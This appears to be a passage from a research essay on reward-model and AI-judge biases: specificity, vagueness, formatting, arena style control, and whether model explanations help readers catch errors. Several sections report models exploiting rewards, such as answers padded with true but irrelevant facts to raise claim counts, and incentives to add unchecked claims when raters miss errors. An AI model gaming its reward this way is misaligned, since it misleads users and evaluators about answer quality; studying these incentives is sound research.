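Concreteness was a minor weakness for the best general-purpose models, which are no longer recent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flipped on 11.2% of the pairs that tested length, more than six times its rate for concreteness. The high figures come from GPT-3.5 and small models fine-tuned as judges. Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger models resist misleading details because of their broader knowledge. This fits the idea that a judge relies on specificity when it can't tell whether the specifics are true.

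Several features of the test's design make these figures hard to interpret. The test kept only pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged correctly, which excludes pairs that misled a strong judge and so makes other strong judges look better. Removing details from the better answer can also make it less useful, so a judge might have a fair reason to change its verdict. Rewriting adds some noise too. Across all the biases tested, one of the two most robust reward models changed from right to wrong 288 times and from wrong to right 243 times. A real bias toward the added features should mostly cause changes from right to wrong, as with Auto-J, which had 1,149 changes to wrong and 201 to right. A flip rate of 7% or 8% may therefore reflect very little bias.

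### When the vague answer wins

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models tend to favor vague answers, which suggests that the models don't simply like specifics. They counted an answer as vague if it made many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. In their example, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer says that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being, which covers more topics but includes hardly anything that could turn out to be false.

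The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of these pairs and chose the vague version far more often than people did. AI judges showed the same tendency. As with length, the labels in the training data don't obviously explain this. But all the questions were about language-technology research, where readers normally want details.

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so raters penalise them less. That could explain why raters sometimes prefer vague answers, but not why they prefer specific ones in other cases.

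A preference for coverage might explain both, though none of these studies tested this hypothesis directly. Suppose a judge gives credit for every relevant point in an answer without considering how much each point rules out. "Cool it promptly, keep it covered, don't store it too long and reheat it thoroughly" makes four points about rice. "Cool it within two hours and eat it within four days" makes two. The judge would pick the first answer, which is vaguer, even though the second is more useful to a cook. If two answers differed only in that one named three extra landmarks, the judge would pick that one, because each name looks like another point.

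The vagueness results fit this account, since the vague answers were meant to make more claims. So do the votes on image questions, where more names usually mean more content. JudgeBiasBench fits less well. Its rewrites were supposed to keep each answer's content and change only its specificity, yet the weaker judges still often changed their verdicts. They may have counted each added number as a new point, or they may have found numbers convincing in themselves.

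To separate these explanations, researchers could write four answers to each question, varying whether the answer makes two points or four and whether its points are all vague or all specific. If coverage matters most, going from two points to four should raise the score more than going from vague to specific.

### When it pays to add a claim

Whatever draws judges to specifics, a model's incentive to include them depends heavily on how often somebody notices that they are wrong. Take an invented scoring scheme in which an extra claim earns an answer 1 point if it is true, or if it is false and nobody notices, and costs 4 points if somebody catches the error. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true and *c* the probability that a rater catches it if it is false. The claim earns 1 point unless it is both false and caught, which leaves the answer 5 points worse off than it would otherwise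 have been:

$$\text{expected gain} = 1 - 5c(1 - p)$$

Leaving the claim out earns nothing, so adding it pays whenever this is above zero.

| Share of errors that raters catch | Adding the claim pays when |
|---|---|
| 100% | *p* is above 0.8 |
| 50% | *p* is above 0.6 |
| 25% | *p* is above 0.2 |
| 10% | always |

Suppose a specific claim gains one point unless raters catch it as false, in which case it loses four. If raters catch every error, the model should add only claims it is more than 80% sure of, which seems a sensible policy. If they catch one error in ten, even a claim certain to be false gains half a point on average (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4).

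One possible fix is a heavier penalty for the errors that raters catch. If raters catch one error in ten, the penalty would have to rise from 4 points to 49 to bring the threshold back up to 0.8. An ordinary preference label can't express a penalty that large because it records only which answer the rater preferred, so an error that one rater in ten catches can lower an answer's win rate by at most ten percentage points.

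The catch rate is also probably lower for the kinds of claims that language models are more likely to get wrong. Many people would notice a wrong capital city, but few would notice a wrong date for a minor treaty. So the pressure to include specifics may be strongest where the specifics are least reliable. OpenAI's rule that its models should round numbers they are unsure of affects *p* rather than the catch rate, by making the claim vaguer until *p* is high enough.

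Even a careful policy produces errors when an answer contains many claims. Suppose an answer has ten claims, each 90% likely to be true, with independent errors. All ten pass the 0.8 threshold, and on average nine are true, but the chance that the whole answer is right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. One error hardly matters in a list of ten film recommendations, but it could matter a lot in ten steps for setting up a medical device. In practice, errors tend to cluster, for example when a model confuses two people with the same name and gets every date wrong. With the same average accuracy, clustering makes a completely correct answer more likely than 35%, but the answers that do contain errors have more of them on average.

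### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance separately

If raters miss most errors, developers can try to catch them with software. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did this in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026), using a checker called VeriScore. One language model splits an answer into separate claims, the software runs a web search on each, and another language model checks whether the results support the claim. The original version took about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for training, so the researchers rebuilt it to take less than five seconds.

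The share of claims with support is called precision, which has nothing to do with how exact the claims are. Rewarding precision alone has an obvious weakness, because an answer with one safe fact scores as well as an answer with fifty correct ones. Rewarding the number of supported claims as well leaves another gap, which turned up early in the researchers' experiments. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it identified him as an immigration attorney, offered no details about his work, and went on to give a large number of correct facts about immigration law. (Wildes defended John Lennon against deportation, so there was plenty to be specific about.)

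They therefore built a reward with three parts. If *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total number of claims,

$$\text{reward} = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \times \text{relevance}$$

The first part is precision, adjusted slightly to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, but each additional supported claim adds less than the one before. Relevance is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the starting model and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

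A higher weight on detail lowers how likely another claim must be to have support before it is worth adding. If nine of an answer's ten claims are supported, the first part of the reward alone favors adding an eleventh only if its chance of being supported is above 82%. A detail weight of 0.1, with natural logarithms, lowers that threshold to 73%.

The researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They fine-tuned it on its own most precise answers and then trained it with different versions of the reward. The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long factual answers. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. μ was 0.1 whenever the reward included relevance.

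| Rewarded in training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

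Rewarding precision alone didn't reduce the number of facts in the answers. This may be partly because the adjusted formula already favours some detail. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.50, one with ten scores 0.91 and one with fifty scores 0.98.

Rewarding precision and detail together produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate in the table. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question, much as in the Leon Wildes case. Counting true claims can't detect this, because the added claims are true. Replacing the detail reward with the relevance reward raised the win rate by 17.5 points and lowered precision by 6.4 points. The researchers chose the model trained with the precision and relevance rewards as their main model. It has no explicit reward for detail,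 but it still gives 23% more supported claims than the starting model.

Weighting detail more heavily produced more claims, but they were less reliable. Compared with the main model, the version with λ = 0.1 gave 15.2 more supported claims per answer and 6.2 more unsupported ones, so about 71% of the net additional claims were supported. Under the hypothetical scoring scheme above, if every error were caught, claims with that rate of support wouldn't be worth adding.

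No people checked these results, which the researchers attribute to the cost. A claim labelled "unsupported" may still be true, because the label means only that the checker found no support for it. The final evaluation also used the same general method as the training reward, although with different models. Even if the figures are right, almost a third of the main model's claims still lacked support.

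In the same study, a helpfulness judge sometimes preferred the less accurate of two models. QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), had a precision of 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen 2.5 32B. The judge, GPT-4o, still preferred QwQ's answers 68% of the time. Those answers contained more supported claims (27.3 compared with 21.9), so the judge may have been rewarding coverage. But coverage doesn't explain why DeepSeek-R1 won 55% of comparisons with DeepSeek-V3, since R1 had both lower precision and fewer supported claims.

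Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Baidu found a similar conflict with a different model and reward. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, they had Qwen2.5-14B answer each training question eight times, checked the claims against Wikipedia, and turned the supported ones into a checklist. One part of their reward was for covering the checklist without contradicting it, and another was for truthfulness, as estimated by a small model that scored every claim in the answer. Smaller rewards for general quality, format and conciseness stayed in place throughout.

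On Factory, a set of especially hard factual questions, the AI judge's preference and the accuracy of the answers moved in opposite directions:

| Rewarded in training | Precision on Factory | Win rate on Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist only | 26.6% | 81.5% |
| Checklist and truthfulness, equally weighted | 35.0% | 65.5% |
| Truthfulness only | 49.2% | 15.3% |

The conflict was milder on LongFact, an easier set. With the checklist reward alone, the model won 95.0% of comparisons, and precision fell slightly from the starting model's 68.5% to 67.2%. Adding truthfulness with equal weight raised precision to 70.4% and barely changed the win rate (94.6%). With truthfulness alone, precision reached 79.3%, but the win rate fell to 36.8%.

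These results partly support the coverage hypothesis, since the answers that covered the most won easily despite their errors. But on LongFact, the model trained only for truthfulness lost most of the comparisons, even though it was more accurate than the starting model and covered slightly more. Either the judge's choices depended on something besides true facts, or the facts were the wrong ones to include, as in the answer about Leon Wildes.

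Chen and colleagues found that rewarding the number of claims as well as precision lowered the win rate. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, which started from a different version of the model, it raised the win rate on LongFact from 29.6% to 70.3%. That version's answers had covered much less to begin with, so the model may have had more relevant facts left to add before it had to turn to irrelevant ones.

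## Lists, headings and other visible structure

Organisation is the order and grouping of an answer's points and the way they connect, while formatting is the visible markup, such as bullets, numbers, headings and bold type. The full rice answer looks better organised than the bare one because it has a heading and bullet points, but five cooking steps can be in the right order in a plain paragraph or jumbled in a bulleted list.

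### What a list adds and what it takes away

Putting an argument into a list can break it. Suppose someone asks whether frying will rescue rice that stood out all evening. A good answer might be: "Frying kills most of the bacteria, but it doesn't destroy the toxin they have already produced, so the rice still isn't safe. Chilling it first won't help, because cold only slows the production of more toxin." As a list, the same answer becomes:

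- Frying kills most of the bacteria.
- The toxin survives frying.
- Chilling slows the production of more toxin.
- The rice isn't safe.

Every line is true, but the list drops the words "but", "so" and "because", so the reader has to work out how the points fit together. Someone who skims the first and third bullets could decide to chill the rice, fry it and eat it.

Instructions usually gain from a list. "Refrigerate the rice within two hours, covered and dated, once it has stopped steaming, which happens faster in a shallow dish" is accurate but awkward to follow at the stove. This version is easier:

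1. Spread the hot rice in a shallow dish.
2. Wait until it stops steaming.
3. Cover it and write the date on the lid.
4. Put it in the fridge within two hours of cooking.

Much of the improvement comes from the new order, which a paragraph could have had too. The numbers also help a cook find the right step again after looking away from the screen.

Researchers mostly measure formatting because software can easily count it. Chat models format text in Markdown, where a hash sign starts a heading and double asterisks surround bold text. Counting such characters doesn't show whether a list suited the question.

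### How often the more structured answer wins

Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena answers with headings, lists and bold type won 19 percentage points more often than other answers of the same length. In Community Alignment, answers that used paragraphs instead of bullet points won 48 points less often, the strongest dislike in that dataset. The second figure may be larger because a single model wrote all the Community Alignment answers, so raters had fewer other differences to judge. This is only a guess, because the two datasets also had different raters and prompts.

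Lists also divided the Community Alignment raters more than any other feature did. Movva and colleagues gave each rater a separate coefficient for preferring prose to lists and assumed that these coefficients follow a bell curve. The average was −0.37 and the standard deviation was 0.42, almost twice the next largest for any feature. A coefficient of zero means no preference and is 0.88 standard deviations above the average, which implies that a little under a fifth of raters prefer prose. The researchers estimate 18%.

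The preference varied with raters' age, education and gender. One rater, who had asked about a scenic bike tour, said that "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". A route is a sequence of stops, so one would expect a list to help here.

An ordinary reward model can't satisfy both groups, because it gives each answer one score for everybody. If most raters prefer lists, people who prefer paragraphs will get lists too. Movva and colleagues tried learning each rater's taste for lists from up to 16 conversations. They chose formatting partly because adapting to it carries little risk, whereas adapting to someone's politics could create an echo chamber. Learning each rater's taste improved predictions slightly, by about one point on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100.

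A third figure comes from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models learn from. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs and found that when only one answer was structured, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. They describe this as the choice of human annotators, but most of the labels didn't come from people. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list the sources of the original 81,973 pairs:

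| Who or what supplied the label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, an earlier reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People rating helpfulness (HelpSteer2) | 7,221 | 9% |
| People labelling harm and refusals (WildGuardMix) | 6,709 | 8% |

Even the WildGuardMix labels don't record anyone's taste in answers, because Liu and colleagues built those pairs by rule, preferring a refusal if the prompt was harmful and a reply if it was harmless. Only about one pair in eleven reflects a person's view of which answer was more helpful. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version of the collection, so the exact shares may differ, but the 65.5% probably reflects in large part the preferences of another reward model.

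### Do reward models share people's taste?

Structure caused the least disagreement in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test with rewritten pairs. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, which the researchers describe as equal to the human rate. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 13% to 15% of the pairs. Individual raters went against the majority in 19% of their votes, even though their own votes helped to form it.

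Most of this agreement could arise simply because the reward models and people both usually choose structure. If a model and a group of people each chose structure 89.5% of the time but otherwise decided independently, they would disagree on 2 × 0.895 × 0.105, or about 19%, of pairs. The measured disagreement, 13% to 15%, isn't far below that. The reward models seem only modestly able to tell which answers people would rather read as prose.

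The rewrites may also have changed the organisation along with the formatting, because GPT-4o was told to make the answer "more structured", which could mean putting the points in a better order. The paper's sample pair left little room for this, since it only turns a sentence listing three benefits of exercise into a numbered list. For the plainer versions, the appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery in place of the one for removing structure. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the two versions may have differed in unintended ways.

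### AI judges, and which people to compare them with

AI judges can have a strong taste for Markdown. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers to 50 questions in both Markdown and plain prose with the same content. Five AI judges, all models available by mid-2025, then compared the versions in both orders. Two people judged 30 of the pairs:

| | Chose Markdown | Chose prose |
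|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |
| Two people, averaged | 57% | 43% |

The model judges could declare a tie, but the people never did. Excluding ties, Llama chose Markdown 96% of the time, while GPT-4o chose it 57% of the time, as did the people. Llama's rate was therefore further from the human rate than the table shows.

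Soumik concludes that the other four judges are biased rather than responding to a real advantage in readability, but the human sample is too small to support this. Only two annotators gave usable answers, and one was Soumik himself, who knew what the study was about and could see which version had the formatting. The two chose Markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed on 53% of the pairs, about what chance would produce. A third annotator picked the first response all 30 times, so those answers were unusable.

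Soumik gives a margin of error of 13 percentage points. That is roughly the margin for 60 independent votes, but these votes came from two people, and another two might have different tastes. If 18% of people prefer prose, as in Community Alignment, about a third of two-person samples would include at least one person who does.

The larger human study suggests otherwise. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited 300 people for their test of structure, and the majority chose the structured version in about 90% of pairs. Compared with that figure, Claude's 83% and the Gemini models' 90% and 97% look fairly normal, and GPT-4o would be the outlier. The studies used different questions and rewriting instructions, so neither human figure is a general standard. To determine whether these judges choose Markdown too often, many people would need to judge the same pairs.

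The judges' preference for Markdown varied by type of question. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose Markdown for mathematics and factual questions but showed no overall preference in creative writing. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing and slightly preferred it for coding. Soumik accepts that the judges may be responding to a real advantage of Markdown on technical questions. The human results aren't broken down by topic, so we can't tell whether the two annotators made the same distinction.

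### How style control works

Public arenas that rank models by votes face a similar problem, since a model may win because voters like its formatting. To correct for this, the operators of Chatbot Arena introduced style control in 2024, and it has been the default view of their leaderboard since May 2025.

The method extends the Bradley–Terry model. An ordinary arena ranking gives each model a strength, β, and predicts votes from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds a term for each difference in style:

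$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f \, \Delta_f\right)$$

Here Δ is the difference between the two answers in feature *f*, γ is that feature's coefficient, and σ is the logistic function. The calculation has four steps:

1. Software counts the tokens, headings, list items and bold passages in both answers.
2. For each vote, it calculates the difference between the answers in every feature and rescales it so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical difference for that arena.
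3. A regression finds the strengths and style coefficients that together best predict all the votes.
4. The arena ranks the models by their strengths alone. This amounts to predicting who would win if the answers had the same measured style.

A feature's coefficient, γ, shows how much the odds of winning change when an answer has one more unit of that feature. If γ is 0.174 for bold type, one more unit multiplies the odds by *e*^0.174, or about 1.19, which is a 19% increase. In an otherwise even contest, that would raise the answer's chance of winning from 50% to 54%.

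Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of votes, and its answers always have one more unit of bold. X's odds of winning are 1.5 to 1. Dividing by 1.19 to adjust for the bold lowers them to 1.26 to 1, or a 56% chance. On the arenas' rating scale, where 400 points mean ten-to-one odds, X's lead shrinks from 70 points to 40.

The regression estimates the effect of bold by checking whether model X does better against model Y on questions where X's lead in bold is larger than usual. It therefore can't estimate anything from a model that always uses the same amount of bold relative to its opponents. As in any regression on natural pairs, the estimate for bold may include some of the effect of content, for instance if X uses more bold when its answers contain more information.

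### Current values from two arenas

The largest recent estimates come from compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models, leaving out ties and measuring only the text visible when the user voted. The table shows how the odds of winning change with one extra unit of each feature.

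| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| List items | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Each row shows how much a feature's coefficient depends on what else is in the regression. Lists look fairly important when they are the only feature, but in the last column their coefficient is too small to distinguish from zero. French voters may still care about lists, because answers with lists also tend to be long and to have bold type and headings, and the credit is divided among all these features in the regression. Length added 8.3% to the odds in the full regression. A measure of varied vocabulary added 16.8%, more than any kind of formatting.

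The association with bold was much weaker in longer conversations. In the regression that included only formatting, it was +30.1% if the user voted after a single exchange and +7.4% if the user voted later. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that visible cues may matter most when voters have little other information. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so the people and questions in the two groups may differ.

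Formatting also seems to have helped more when it suited the task. Code blocks raised the odds by 13.1% for programming requests and lowered them by 6.1% for writing tasks. Bold raised them by 38.9% for requests for advice. The estimate for bold in translation was negative, but too uncertain to rule out zero. The researchers sorted the requests with an unvalidated keyword system, which left about a third of them in a category called "other".

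*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a second set of estimates. Ten AI agents each trained the same base model into an assistant, and visitors at a conference and online compared the results. The agents then received the votes on their models and trained them further before a second vote. The table converts the style coefficients from this study and from the original arena in 2024 into changes in the odds of winning, with 95% intervals in brackets.

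| Feature | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Original arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +18% (−4% to +45%) | +48% (+27% to +75%) | +28% |
| List items | +34% (+13% to +62%) | +25% (+7% to +44%) | +3% |
| Headings | −1% (−17% to +19%) | +12% (−2% to +29%) | +2% |
| Bold | +25% (+3% to +56%) | −1% (−15% to +18%) | +2% |

In 2024, length accounted for nearly all of the effect of style, and a unit of list items raised the odds of winning by only 3%. In RSI Arena, a unit of list items raised the odds by 34% in the first stage and 25% in the second. Bold went from a clear advantage to none within about two weeks, but that change could be chance, since there were only 795 votes in the first stage and 1,096 in the second.

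One unit of a feature means something different here than in the French table. For compar:IA, the researchers used the plain difference in counts, so 60 list items against 40 is a larger difference than three against one. Huang and colleagues divided the difference by the total, which makes three against one larger (0.5 compared with 0.2). Still, it is striking that bold is the most robust predictor in the French data, while lists are in RSI Arena. Both arenas provide good evidence that voters tend to choose longer and more heavily formatted answers, but weak evidence about which feature is responsible.

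### How far the rankings move

Style control preserves the broad order of models. In the French data, ratings before and after controlling for formatting correlated at 0.985. Some models still moved many places, because many have similar ratings and a small adjustment can move one past a dozen others. Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. When the researchers also controlled for length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

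On the live compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, the change was even larger for some models. With style control, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium fell from 2nd to 28th. The controlled ranking will seem more believable to anyone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model, but Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this isn't independent evidence, because that belief came from other evaluations.

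RSI Arena provides an example of such a correction. In a targeted round of the second stage, visitors preferred NVIDIA's own assistant to the one trained by GPT-6 Astra in 39 of 65 comparisons, and preferred the Astra-trained model in 18. With style control, the two models have almost the same rating in that stage, 1,061 and 1,054.

### Does style control remove bias or quality?

The formatting may have helped those 39 visitors, in which case a correction that treats the two models as equal removes a real difference in helpfulness. Stronger models may also structure their answers better, and style control would then penalise them for it. In the French data, the models with higher raw ratings used more formatting.

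Research on learning suggests that visible structure can help readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies with about 12,000 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people remember more of what they studied and apply it better. Studying a lesson is different from choosing between two chatbot answers, but both involve finding the important parts of an unfamiliar text.

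If formatting only distorted the votes, removing its influence should bring an arena's ranking closer to tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the French rankings with seven capability benchmarks, including science questions and programming tasks. Correcting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement on all seven. On the broadest benchmark, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. All these differences could be due to chance, so they don't show that style control makes rankings worse, but they count against the claim that it reveals which models are more capable. These benchmarks don't measure whether an answer is easy to use, though, which is the benefit in dispute.

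One could reply that a developer can often get more headings out of a model by adding a sentence to its instructions, whereas making the model more knowledgeable is much harder. So even if formatting helps readers, someone choosing a model for its knowledge would want to know how it compares with others once formatting is set aside. On this view, the raw and controlled rankings measure different things, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing them side by side. They also want arenas to describe the correction as a design choice that may discount part of what makes an answer good.

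This seems the best defence of style control, but the method still averages across questions. Each feature has a single coefficient, so four numbered steps on cooling rice get the same deduction as four bullets that break up the argument about frying it. The steps may deserve more credit than the average and the bullets less. Separate coefficients for different tasks would help if the arena could sort the tasks reliably.

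Zilinskas and colleagues propose an experiment in which an arena randomly adds or removes formatting without changing the content. This would show whether markup changes votes, though not whether it helps readers. Style control changes the leaderboard but not the votes, so a reward model trained on those votes will still learn to prefer formatted answers unless its developer corrects for formatting separately.

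## Explanations of why an answer holds

The sentence about spores and their toxin in the full rice answer explains why the rice has to cool quickly, but not why it keeps for three to four days. The same sentence can therefore appear beside the false-number answer's figure of ten days without contradicting it. A reader who checks the sentence will find it correct and still have no reason to doubt the number.

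### What counts as an explanation

An answer has explanatory depth when it gives the cause, mechanism or reason it depends on. One test is whether the answer would have to change if the reason were false. If cooking killed the spores, refrigerating the rice quickly would matter much less, so the spores' survival does explain the two-hour rule. For the storage limit, a better explanation is that cold slows bacteria without stopping them, so the risk grows each day. This explains only why there is a limit. To explain why it is four days and not six, an answer would need to say how fast the bacteria grow and how much risk the agency was willing to accept.

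Other kinds of text can look like an explanation without passing this test:

- A restatement repeats the answer in different words: "Rice keeps for three to four days because after that it is no longer safe to eat."
- Background is true and on topic, but the answer doesn't depend on it: "Rice is a staple food for about half the world's people."
- A justification composed afterwards starts from a chosen answer and looks for support: "Ten days, because the cold stops bacteria from growing."

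A justification written after the answer can still be sound, as when a mathematician guesses a result and then finds a valid proof. But a language model will usually produce a justification for whatever answer it has given, so the existence of one is very weak evidence that the answer is right, and the reader has to judge the justification itself.

### The case for rewarding explanation

Explanations deserve reward if they let readers check the reasoning behind an answer and reject the answer when the reasoning fails. Readers can also apply the reasoning to cases the answer didn't mention. For example, a cook who knows only how many days cooked rice keeps can't tell whether reheating makes rice safe after it has been left out all evening, but a cook who knows that bacteria in the rice can produce a toxin that survives heat can work out that it doesn't.

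A model's explanation may not show what its answer rests on. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers could manipulate a model's stated reasoning without changing its predictions. This matters to anyone who takes a detailed explanation as a sign that the model worked the answer out, though it may not matter to a reader who only needs a sound argument, since an argument can be sound however the model arrived at its answer.

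Several experiments have tested whether readers can check an explanation, whether they catch errors when they do, and whether they can apply what they learned in other situations.

### Longer explanations make readers more confident

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. The questions were academic multiple-choice problems and trivia, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. The models always chose an answer before writing the explanation.

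In the experiment on length, 179 participants judged 40 answers each. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement of how sure the model was. Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in those with long ones. Each question appeared about equally often in each version, so better answers can't account for the extra confidence.

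The longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one more likely to be correct 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, a difference that could be chance. Guessing would achieve 50%. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer between 75% and 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

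This was a hard test for explanations because participants had little to check them against. Most didn't know the subjects, and the trivia group was told not to look anything up. When people taking the multiple-choice test overruled the model, they were right only 33% of the time.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. Participants chose a panel on their own, then saw the AI's choice, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer after each. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's choice and stayed about the same (48.8%) after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after they saw the AI's choice (3.66 to 3.61) but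 rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Only some of the explanations were in words, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The others were heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced a different model.

### Explanations of wrong answers

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether readers catch errors. In the study, 80 crowd workers each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. The workers were divided into groups of 16, and each group saw different material. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third also saw a short verdict and explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages.

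| What people saw | Correct on all claims | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Explanations raised overall accuracy as much as the passages did, and people needed about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people agreed with it in 65% of their judgements and did worse than those who had no help. They also took about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages.

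The value of explanations depends on how often they are right. Compared with the passages, the explanation raised readers' accuracy by 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lowered it by 19 when ChatGPT was wrong. If readers always responded this way, explanations would help more than passages overall whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of these claims, and a current model would probably do better. Explanations from a more accurate model would be more useful on average, even if readers still accepted two out of three wrong ones.

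For preference data, the effect of explanations when an answer is wrong matters more than their average effect, because a rater who believes a wrong explanation will reward the error.

Making an explanation more persuasive doesn't seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All participants saw a table of facts about each person and a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o was instructed to give its prediction before explaining it, and its predictions were right roughly 67% to 76% of the time.

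Neither the presence of an explanation nor its style detectably affected accuracy. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve. The extremely persuasive style, which included exaggerated and manipulative language, didn't increase reliance further. Some participants may have found it off-putting.

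The explanations in this study could do little more than interpret facts that participants could already see. A participant could confirm that a student had missed only two classes, but couldn't check whether that made a pass likely enough to bet on.

### Explanations that did expose errors

Cohen and colleagues found a very different result with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They divided 80 people into four groups and chose the questions so that the AI answered 60% of them correctly.

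| What people saw | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and a human expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to exceed the AI's 60% accuracy. This fits the argument for rewarding explanation, although they still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

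The gain in overall accuracy is better supported than the gain in catching errors. Cohen and colleagues report identical test results for both, which is probably a copying mistake, and they report follow-up comparisons between the groups only for overall accuracy. Each group had only 20 people.

In a similar study by the same researchers using visual puzzles, the group that read Claude's explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors. The group that saw probabilities corrected 37.5%, though the differences between groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The results may differ from the LSAT study because readers can compare each step of an explanation with the text of an LSAT question, whereas a visual puzzle requires them to match words to shapes. But the explanations also came from different models, and ChatGPT-5 may have explained the LSAT questions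 more clearly than Claude explained the puzzles.

An explanation may also add little if readers can already check the answer themselves. In Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), *Justified or Just Convincing?*, 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test judged whether a model's solutions to competition problems were right. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the final answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. Each student made eight judgements in each condition, so the difference is four judgements out of 152 and could easily be chance.

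### Using an explanation in a new case

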